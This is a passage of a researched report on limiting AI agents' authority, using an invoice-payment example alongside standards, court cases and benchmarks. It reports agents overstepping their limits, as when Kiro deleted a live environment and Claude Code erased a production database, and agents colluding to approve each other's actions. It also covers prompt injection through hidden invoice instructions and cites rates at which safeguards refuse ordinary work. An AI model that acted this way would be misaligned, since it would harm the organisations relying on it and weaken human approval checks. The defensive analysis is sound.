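The missing control has to check the content. It could be a trusted step that decides which information may leave, or a monitor that searches outgoing messages for secrets. In the researchers' test, such a monitor stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending confidential information to people entitled to it. Sometimes a simple rule is enough. The finance system could require the payment reference to match the invoice number exactly, so the agent couldn't put a message there. Checking whether the boxes arrived takes more work, because someone has to compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record.

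A monitor's protection also depends on the grants it enforces. When the researchers added one external destination "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before. Other mistakes, such as leaving out a permission that the task needed, blocked legitimate work. Staff will notice a missing permission when the agent can't finish a task, but an unnecessary one may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

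### When the plan comes after the grant

Because the agent chooses how to reach a goal, the company can't be sure which permissions it will need. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest that least privilege should start with the choice of plan. For example, the agent could read Tarn's PDF with software on the company's computers or upload it to an outside service. Uploading it would require permission to send a supplier's invoice outside the company, which the task doesn't need.

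If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs and G is the current grant, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G

If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for a wider grant, accept a less complete result or ask Ines what she wants. Counting permissions doesn't always identify the best plan, because one plan may need access to sensitive records inside the company while another sends less sensitive data outside, and somebody has to decide which is worse.

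The agent may have to look at the invoice before it can plan, so Zhou and Zhang propose granting authority in stages. In the first stage, the agent might read the invoice, the purchase order and Tarn's supplier record. It then proposes a plan and gets a separate grant to enter and release that one invoice. Reading first is safer than holding all the permissions from the start, but an agent with wide reading access still has more secrets to leak and comes across more hidden instructions.

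The agent can use what it reads to choose among actions the grant already allows, but what it reads shouldn't widen the grant. If the grant covers payment to Tarn's account on file, the agent can look up that account in the supplier record. If the PDF contains a request to pay a different account, the agent needs new authority, which only someone entitled to grant it can give.

MCP has a procedure for adding permissions during a task. When a tool refuses a request, its reply can list the missing permissions. The agent's software then asks for a new token with those permissions plus the ones it requested earlier. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that this suits long tasks where the required permissions become clear only as the agent works.

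It also widens the grant as the task proceeds. An agent that reads an invoice, enters it and then asks to release the payment ends up with all three permissions in one token, although it never needed them together. A hidden instruction late in the task can therefore do more damage than one at the start. The company could issue a separate token for each stage and let the old ones expire. The agent would then send more requests to the authorisation server, and some of them would interrupt Ines.

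### What the standards specify

At the end of 2026, standards for tokens are more mature than those for agents. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They give US agencies and cloud providers recommendations for issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). These recommendations are useful for agents, but they don't settle how much authority an agent should have.

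NIST's work on that question is at an earlier stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists questions and standards that might help, including OAuth and MCP, but sets no requirements. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper and a planned project to demonstrate how companies can identify and authorise agents. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments. NIST has also begun a series of posts on the subject, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

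OpenID Connect, an established standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets a service confirm which user has signed in. Standards for passing that user's authority to an agent are still under discussion. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A third effort, AIMS, is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

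Several IETF drafts address gaps in token exchange. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that OAuth has no consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different types of token. Current products show this inconsistency. The standard by Jones and colleagues puts the user in the `sub` field and the agent in `act`. Red Hat's demonstration does the reverse, and one of the methods AWS describes puts the agent in `sub` and the user in a separate field. A finance system built for the standard order would read Red Hat's token as Ines acting for the agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers longer chains and offers six ways to record and check which agents took part.

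The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an agent's software to request a token for a particular tool server, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. The companion *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a tool server to pass the agent's token on to another service. For example, a server that receives a token for reading invoices can't forward it to a bank and must get a separate token instead. The document also recommends short-lived tokens.

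But authorisation is optional in MCP, and tools that run on the user's own computer are supposed to take their credentials from their environment instead. If that environment contains Ines's key, the tool uses her authority and the agent is impersonating her again.

Companies can also control access through their existing staff login system by using *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The login system decides which tool servers Ines's software may reach, so she doesn't have to approve each one. An administrator can revoke her access in one place, and according to the documentation, this takes effect immediately. But in the process the documentation describes, the tool server doesn't check with the login system before each call, so a token that Ines's software already has may keep working until it expires. The extension became stable in June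 2026, according to WorkOS, which sells login software, but it is never on by default.

Many MCP servers don't follow even the basic rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which examined 7,973 live servers. More than 40% offered tools without authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw in how they handled it.

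## Letting an agent into someone else's service

The finance office can give its agent a narrow grant in the finance system because the company runs that system, but the company doesn't run the bank's website. If Ines tells the agent to log in there and check whether Tarn Packaging's payment has gone out, she has agreed to the agent's access. The bank may not have agreed, and neither may her employer, which owns the account.

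The bank has its own reasons to object. It may have to refund a fraudulent payment, and it agreed to give access to Ines, not to a program run by a company it has no contract with. Ines can answer that she is entitled to see the account and should be free to choose her tools. In 2026, Amazon and the AI company Perplexity took a similar dispute to a US appeals court.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional agent that the court calls the Assistant. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes how the Assistant works when someone asks it to find a product on Amazon:

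1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the user's browser is showing.
2. It sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers analyse them and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser carries out the instructions and sends the requests to Amazon.

The Assistant can also buy things through the user's password-protected account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, a label a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Amazon could have used that label to recognise and block the Assistant.

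Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show under the CFAA that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, either without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show that the access caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

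On 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the disputed conduct while a case continues. The court found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, regardless of what Amazon's customers had permitted. Perplexity appealed. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae* on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and three other organisations.

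### Why the route of the requests mattered

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to ask whether Perplexity had authorisation. It therefore left open whether a customer's consent outweighs Amazon's refusal.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person or an organisation. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, so only the user or Perplexity, as a company, could have broken the law. The court took access to mean entering a computer system. Because the user's computer communicated with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did so directly,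 the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals just for using an AI-assisted browser. It also found little evidence that Amazon needed urgent protection. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the court considered this argument weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns did not persuade the court either. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the court added that the injunction "would impair consumer choice".

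The result might have been different if Perplexity had run the browser on its own servers and logged in from there. In either design, the developer receives images of the user's account and chooses what to click, and a hidden instruction on a web page could redirect the agent. But a developer that runs the browser itself may also hold many customers' passwords or open sessions, so one break-in could expose them all. The legal distinction reflects this difference in risk, though it has little bearing on whether the agent will do what the user asked.

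### What the court left open

The court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley notes that the answer could be different if an agent had more autonomy or its developer had more control over it. The court also ruled only on who was likely to win on the evidence so far, and the case continues.

Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ Labs, which collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not unauthorised access under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

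If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. In his view, if websites can enforce any restriction they write, ordinary people could face legal trouble for failing to read the terms. But if websites can't, a site that has clearly refused agents has little legal support for that refusal.

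Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling relied on an account of how those servers work, so a serious error in it could change the outcome.

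### Consent, purpose and shared passwords

In an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit gave more weight to the service's refusal. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to send messages promoting itself. Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it, but Power Ventures carried on. The court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had objected. It reasoned that a bank can throw out a visitor who arrives with a shotgun, even if a customer has lent him the key to a safe deposit box.

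That reasoning seems to favour Amazon, which had also refused in advance. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the two cases because Power Ventures had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and because the earlier court had assumed access without examining the question. So *Power Ventures* remains good law, and a developer whose own servers log in to a bank after the bank has objected faces a greater legal risk under it than Perplexity did.

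In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the CFAA, because that requires entering parts of a computer that are off limits, whatever the person's reason for using the permitted parts. Suppose the bank lets Ines view every supplier payment, and she has her agent copy them for a competitor. Under Van Buren, her motive alone would not make this a CFAA violation, though the copying could break other laws and she would probably lose her job.

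In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, proposed that someone who uses another person's password has authorisation while acting as that person's agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, but loses it when they use the password for their own ends. The Ninth Circuit treats the Assistant as a tool, so the test would apply to the company behind it. A developer whose software logs in to check Ines's payment would pass, but it would fail if it also used the session to collect her employer's transactions for its own product.

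An overeager action is harder to classify. An agent that moves money between two of the company's accounts to avoid an overdraft is trying to help Ines, but she never asked for the transfer. A court could read her instructions afterwards and decide whether they covered it. The bank receives only a valid session and a request, so it can't apply Kerr's test when it decides whether to allow the transfer.

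### JPMorgan's refusal

The Amazon ruling doesn't require any service to let agents in. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems because the risk to customers and the bank was too great. A spokesperson said the bank refuses access when it detects an outside agent trying to get in with a customer's credentials (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* that other large US banks are restricting agents too.

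JPMorgan still lets customers share data through open banking providers, companies that connect bank accounts to other apps with the customer's permission. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September, reads balances, transactions and investment holdings through one of these companies, Plaid. An agent with this access can tell a customer that a bill is due but can't pay it.

There is little public evidence that customers' agents have caused harm at banks. Axios reported that some had reached accounts and appeared to go beyond their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Hong also cites a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. The campaign shows what attackers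 can do with agents, but refusing a customer's bill-paying agent would not have stopped it. The better argument for JPMorgan's policy, which doesn't depend on past harm, is that a password gives an agent all of the customer's authority.

The policy may also help JPMorgan commercially. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) compares it to the bank's 2025 dispute with Plaid, which ended with an agreement for paid access to data. JPMorgan had found that only 13% of the data requests it received came from customers making transactions. An employee complained in a memo that such requests were "massively taxing our systems", according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). As that title suggests, such a deal can strengthen the two large companies that make it, while smaller rivals may struggle to pay for the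 same access.

JPMorgan also has plans for agents. American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce* describes its partnership with the software company Mirakl to let agents work with merchants' product catalogues. The security concern could still be valid, since a bank could reasonably refuse shared passwords even if it had no products to protect. The competitive motive will be easier to judge if JPMorgan ever lets agents make payments, because observers could then compare its terms for outside developers with those for its partners.

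### The choices open to a service

A service can try to block agents, let them act as the user, or give them a separate way in.

| Choice | Security | Attribution | User choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block agents | Stops the agents that the service can recognise | Agents that get through still look like users | People do the work by hand or use the service's own agent |
| Allow agents as the user | An agent can do whatever the user can | Records show only the user | People can use any agent, but can't limit its access |
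| Offer a separate channel | The service can limit what agents do and cut off one agent at a time | Records can show the user and the agent | People can use only the agents and actions that the service accepts |

Blocking works best against agents that identify themselves. If Amazon blocks every browser that does so, developers have a reason to leave the label out, as Perplexity did. Amazon must then look for other signs, such as how quickly someone clicks, and will sometimes block a person by mistake. Blocking is still worthwhile when an agent collects passwords. Amazon shut Muse out of its store in September because, it said, the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.

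Letting agents act as the user takes a service almost no setup, but the service can't tell from its records who made a disputed payment. American Banker notes that the payments industry has yet to decide how an agent's involvement changes liability under rules that took decades to develop. PYMNTS found that only 35% of customers would let an agent access their saved payment credentials.

The German bank Scalable Capital took the third approach in August. Its customers can connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to analyse their investments, set up savings plans and place trades. Customers have to approve each trade, and the agents can't make payments or withdraw money. A hijacked agent could still suggest a bad investment, but it couldn't transfer the customer's money to someone else.

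An agent that uses a separate channel needs a way to prove who it is and whom it works for, such as a delegation token. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, under which a personal agent would identify itself to a business and get the customer's permission. A common standard would save developers from building a different connection for every shop and bank. Each service could still decide which agents to accept and how much to charge them.

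A channel also has to be useful enough that people stop sharing passwords. Read-only access lets Ines's agent confirm that the payment to Tarn Packaging has gone out, but she still has a reason to give the agent her login if she wants it to make the next payment. Her bank could remove much of that reason by letting the agent prepare payments to suppliers already on file and requiring Ruth to approve each one.

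## Dividing a sensitive task among agents and people

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down in a region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. AWS treated its agents as extensions of the engineers who ran them, so Kiro had its operator's permissions. A change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but this one did not.

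Amazon disputed the story and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

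Both accounts of the cause can be true. If a misconfigured role gave the engineer too much access, the agent had it too, and nobody else had to agree before it acted. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This separation of duties protects against careless engineers as well as agents. In a later statement about unrelated outages on its shopping site, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

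A developer who works alone can still act as the second participant in a sensitive task. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Anthropic's Claude Code when a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to erase the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and blamed himself for letting the agent both make and execute the changes. He could have been the second participant if the agent had only been able to propose the deletion.

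### When one agent works for both sides

The finance office could lose its separation of duties even if nobody's permissions change. Ines enters invoices and releases payments, and Ruth approves them. Suppose they both start using the same agent. Ines tells it to process Tarn Packaging's invoice. Ruth has forty approvals waiting and tells it to approve anything that looks normal. The agent enters the invoice with Ines's permissions, approves it with Ruth's, and releases the money with Ines's.

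Each grant is narrow, and the log shows two people, but one agent made every decision. If Tarn's PDF contains a hidden instruction, it can influence both the entry and the approval. The k-user rule won't detect this problem if the company applies it only to people, because Ines and Ruth hold the same permissions as before. The company has to count the agent as a user too, with every permission it can use on anyone's behalf.

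Separate agents for Ines and Ruth are safer, but only if one can't persuade the other to approve. Ines's agent might tell Ruth's agent that the payment is urgent, and Ruth's agent might approve it to be helpful. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an analysis in which Kovrr, a cyber-risk company, observes that a person can't approve their own request but agents can, "by routing through each other". The invoice agent could also start a sub-agent and tell it to approve the invoice. The log would show the sub-agent as a new principal, even though it was following the invoice agent's instructions.

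*L3M*, by Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon (2026), describes software for running agents that tries to enforce the rule that nobody who can author an effect may also authorise it. An agent can pass some of its authority to a sub-agent but can never grant authority to itself, and a computer-checked proof covers this for the records that agents can write. When an agent proposes a risky action, a second model judges it. That model has no tools, so it can't carry out the action.

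For the finance office, a workable rule is that no agent may act for two people on the same invoice or take instructions from both the person who prepares a payment and the person who approves it. Ruth's and Ines's agents would still read the same PDF, perhaps using the same model.

### Whether two copies of a model are independent

Kiro now offers a model as the second participant, to review actions that the user's own rules don't cover. The reviewer, an Anthropic model, approves the action, blocks it or asks the user (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). Kiro's agent can also run on an Anthropic model, so the agent and its reviewer may come from the same developer.

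Two copies of a model can have separate identities, grants and logs, so access-control software can count them as two principals. How much the second copy adds depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a share p of false invoices, and φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that gets past both is

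p² + φ × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of false invoices, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when their blind spots are identical. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. With that correlation between their errors, the two reviewers would together miss about 4.5% of the false invoices, which is better than one reviewer but far worse than two independent ones.

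Kohli's models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.128), and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The exact correlation may not apply to invoices, which are a different task, especially since people often disagree about Kohli's sentences.

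Buying models from different companies may not stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer, and also for more accurate models, even from different developers. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, so a finance office can't always tell from the names whether it has bought two different models.

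Using a different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges, and found that the two types tended to be wrong on the same cases.

A different model can still catch some extra errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%, still missing more than four in ten. But this combination didn't clearly beat two reviews by the other model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

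*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten recent models as code reviewers. Each piece of wrong code rested on false assumptions and had a correct counterpart by the same author. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No model told more than 19% of the pairs apart. The models had only the information the experiment gave them, so a reviewer that could test the assumptions might do better.

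These figures all concern accidental errors. Two copies of a model that read the same document should count as one safeguard against prompt injection, since they share the same weaknesses. Their agreement is also weak evidence that they are correct, because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that a consistent shared error produces no contradiction that a check could detect. The paper's method looks for such errors in the models' internal activity, which customers of commercial models usually can't see.

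Giving the reviewer different information is probably more useful. A reviewer that receives only the amount, the account number and the warehouse's delivery record, and never opens Tarn's PDF, can't follow an instruction hidden in the PDF's other text. Some of that checking doesn't need a model. A short program can compare the account number with the one on file, and a supplier's explanation of why the number has changed won't affect the result.

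### Measuring how many participants an action needs

AuthorityLens, the framework by Chen and colleagues, measures how a working system divides authority by determining how many principals each outcome requires under the system's actual configuration. The k-user rule instead sets a minimum number of people in advance.

An outcome is a result such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder, whichever tool the agent uses to do it. For each outcome, Chen and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient groups. The members of such a group can bring about the outcome together, and can't do it if any of them is missing. The finance office could set up payments in three ways:

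- If the agent has no access to payments and nobody else in the system does, no group can pay Tarn.
- If the agent has permission to release payments, it is a sufficient group by itself.
- If the agent can only request a payment and Ruth has to approve it, the smallest group is the agent and Ruth. Adding Piotr makes no difference, because the other two can pay without him.

Three measures summarise these groups over a fixed list of outcomes:

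- System authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- Authority separation is the average number of principals in the smallest group, over the outcomes that the system can bring about.
- Principal authority is a score for one participant. It gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if the smallest group that includes it has two members, ⅓ if that group has three, and 0 if it can't contribute. The score is the average over the whole list.

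Chen and colleagues used a list of 599 outcomes, including reading private files, granting access and deploying software. They tested three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. In the mode where Codex asks the user for approval, the system could bring about 597 of the outcomes. The agent could do 318 of these alone and needed the user for the other 279. The measures are therefore

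system authority = 597 / 599 ≈ 0.997

authority separation = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 ≈ 1.467

agent's authority = (318 × 1 + 279 × ½) / 599 ≈ 0.764

user's authority = (279 × ½) / 599 ≈ 0.233

The results for the main modes were:

| Product and mode | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Outcomes that one principal can bring about alone | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user | 597 | 318 | 1.467 |
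| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.092 |

The names of the modes are a poor guide to these numbers. Full Access lets Codex do only two more things, but the agent no longer needs anyone's agreement for the other 279. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the agent's ordinary editing tool, yet the agent can still reach the same outcomes as in Build mode by other means, without involving the user. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, which makes most of the outcomes impossible.

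#### Another holder or another participant

If the finance office gives a second invoice agent permission to release payments, either agent can pay Tarn alone, and each scores 1 for that outcome. Chen and colleagues call this replication. Under separation, the new agent has to approve what the first one proposes, so neither can pay without the other, and each scores ½.

Sub-agents in the tested products mostly duplicate the authority of the agent that starts them. A sub-agent started by Codex has the same score as its parent agent. OpenCode's Explore sub-agent, which is meant to look through code, can bring about all 537 outcomes alone. If a company has ten agents in its payment system, each may therefore be able to make an unauthorised payment without any additional check from the others.

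A reviewer that checks other agents' actions may also have access of its own. In one of Codex's modes, a reviewing model decides in the user's place whether to allow the 279 outcomes that need approval. It can also bring about another 134 outcomes on its own, although 104 of these only involve reading. L3M avoids this by giving its reviewer no tools.

AuthorityLens shows which outcomes a system makes possible, but not how likely they are. Its score weights every outcome equally, so the finance office should look separately at the few that move money. If the researchers missed a way to bring about an outcome, it may need fewer participants than they found. They also count every reviewer as a full participant, even one that makes the same mistakes as the agent or approves everything. The average of 2.837 required participants for Gemini's most heavily reviewed mode could therefore involve far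 fewer independent judgements.

### A planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor

Jing tested whether dividing an agent's work actually stops dangerous actions. The test system has four roles:

1. A planner proposes an action.
2. A policy gate, which is a program with fixed rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
3. An executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
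4. An auditor regularly reviews the record of what happened.

The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the record. Jing assumed that an attacker already controls the agent, so the controls have to work no matter what the agent proposes.

The benchmark has 313 cases. Of these, 54 are ordinary work, 74 are openly dangerous actions and 122 are dangerous actions in disguise. Another 31 involve changing an action after its approval or misusing an approval, and 32 involve faults such as a missing rules file. Five of the disguised actions could never have run, so Jing measured attack success on the other 117:

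| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded, of 117 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a program can reach. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past the four roles, about a quarter of the total fall from 115 to 9. The sandbox limits what the executor can do after the other roles have made a mistake, but it doesn't divide any duties. Separation of duties therefore explains at most the fall to 30.8%, and a simple gate had already produced more than half of the total fall.

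The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result had an effect, or 7.6%. The two rates are close partly by luck, because the model had not predicted an effect for any of the five. One of them deleted a file outside the area where the agent was allowed to work. In a separate comparison, turning the real sandbox off let through 45 more of 88 attacks, so the sandbox clearly makes a large difference.

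The full system wrongly refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of these tasks. It allowed the agent to work in some folders that the sandbox then blocked, so a company could avoid some of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries.

#### Why a written rule was not enough

Jing also tested Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra without a gate. Each model received a written rule to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, then decided what to do in 150 of the cases, five times per case. By Jing's count, the models permitted 78% of the openly dangerous actions and 95% of the disguised ones.

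This count is harsh because Jing treated a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent might end up approving its own request. GPT-6 Astra therefore counts as permitting every dangerous action, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its decisions. If Ruth were there to answer, many of those requests would have been useful. Jing applied the same assumption to the gate, so the comparison is consistent, but the samples differed, and we can infer little from the models' figures about an office where a person answers.

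The models' inconsistency is a stronger argument against relying on the rule. Even at the setting that should make their answers most repeatable, they gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A gate with fixed rules always gives the same answer, so if its rules miss something, the error repeats and somebody can find and fix it.

The evaluator built the system and tested it on only one Windows computer. The test didn't include agents that collude or payments that follow every rule but go to the wrong company. It still supports the case for putting the gate outside the model and a sandbox behind the gate.

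### Approvals that fit one action and work once

Ruth's approval of "the Tarn invoice" doesn't stop the agent from paying a different amount or a different account. In the earlier example, Ines could change the account number after Ruth had approved the payment. An agent with the same permissions could do it within a second, and Ruth's approval would still appear valid.

The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact content of the action. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, called a digest, and changing one digit of the data produces a different digest. For the payment to Tarn Packaging, the process could work as follows:

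1. The agent prepares a payment with the supplier's name, the full account number, the amount, the currency and the invoice number.
2. The gate computes the digest of the payment and shows the payment to Ruth.
3. Ruth approves, and the gate stores her approval with the digest.
4. Just before paying, the executor computes the digest again from the payment it is about to send.
5. If the two match and nobody has used the approval before, the executor marks it as used and sends the payment.

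The digest has to cover the account number itself. If it covers only a reference such as "supplier 217", someone can change the account in the supplier's record without changing the digest. Ruth also has to see the same data the gate used. Otherwise she might read one account number on her screen and approve the digest of another.

The first version of Jing's system tied approvals to a description of the intended action, so an attacker could change the file that carried it out. In two of seven tests, the altered action deleted a decoy file. After Jing made the executor check the file's exact content, none of the seven altered actions ran. Across the 31 cases of changed actions and misused approvals, this check raised the number of blocked attacks from 19 to 28.

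An approval that works twice is also dangerous, even if nobody changes the payment, because Ruth's genuine approval could let Tarn receive €18,400 twice. An earlier version of Jing's system blocked only 78% of attempts to reuse an approval, and making each approval valid for only one use blocked all of them. The executor itself should record that it has used the approval, because a separate program might fail to do so and leave the approval usable. If the bank doesn't reply, the executor shouldn't reuse the approval to try again. Ruth should approve a new payment once the company knows that the first one failed.

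*Provable Compliance* (2026) applies the same idea to payments that need two approvers. The system issues a one-time payment credential only if both have approved the same digest. Without that condition, Ruth might approve €18,400 and a second manager €81,400, and the record would show two approvals even though the amounts differed. The proposal also separates the authority to pay from other access. Its example agent can review invoices and propose payments throughout a session, but its session credential doesn't authorise it to pay anything.

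### Choosing which steps to split and with whom

Requiring a second participant for everything would remove most of the reason for having an agent. The following procedure adapts the one used for employees to a task that agents and people share.

1. List the outcomes that could do harm, such as money leaving the company or a supplier's account number changing. Listing tools isn't enough, because an agent may have several ways to bring about the same outcome.

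2. Set aside what the company can easily undo. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the tool calls made by one AWS team's agent only read data, which leaves few to gate. Reading still needs a limit if the agent can also send messages, since a leak can't be undone. In L3M, Eisenach and colleagues give the two jobs to separate processes, so one with access to private data can't send it out.

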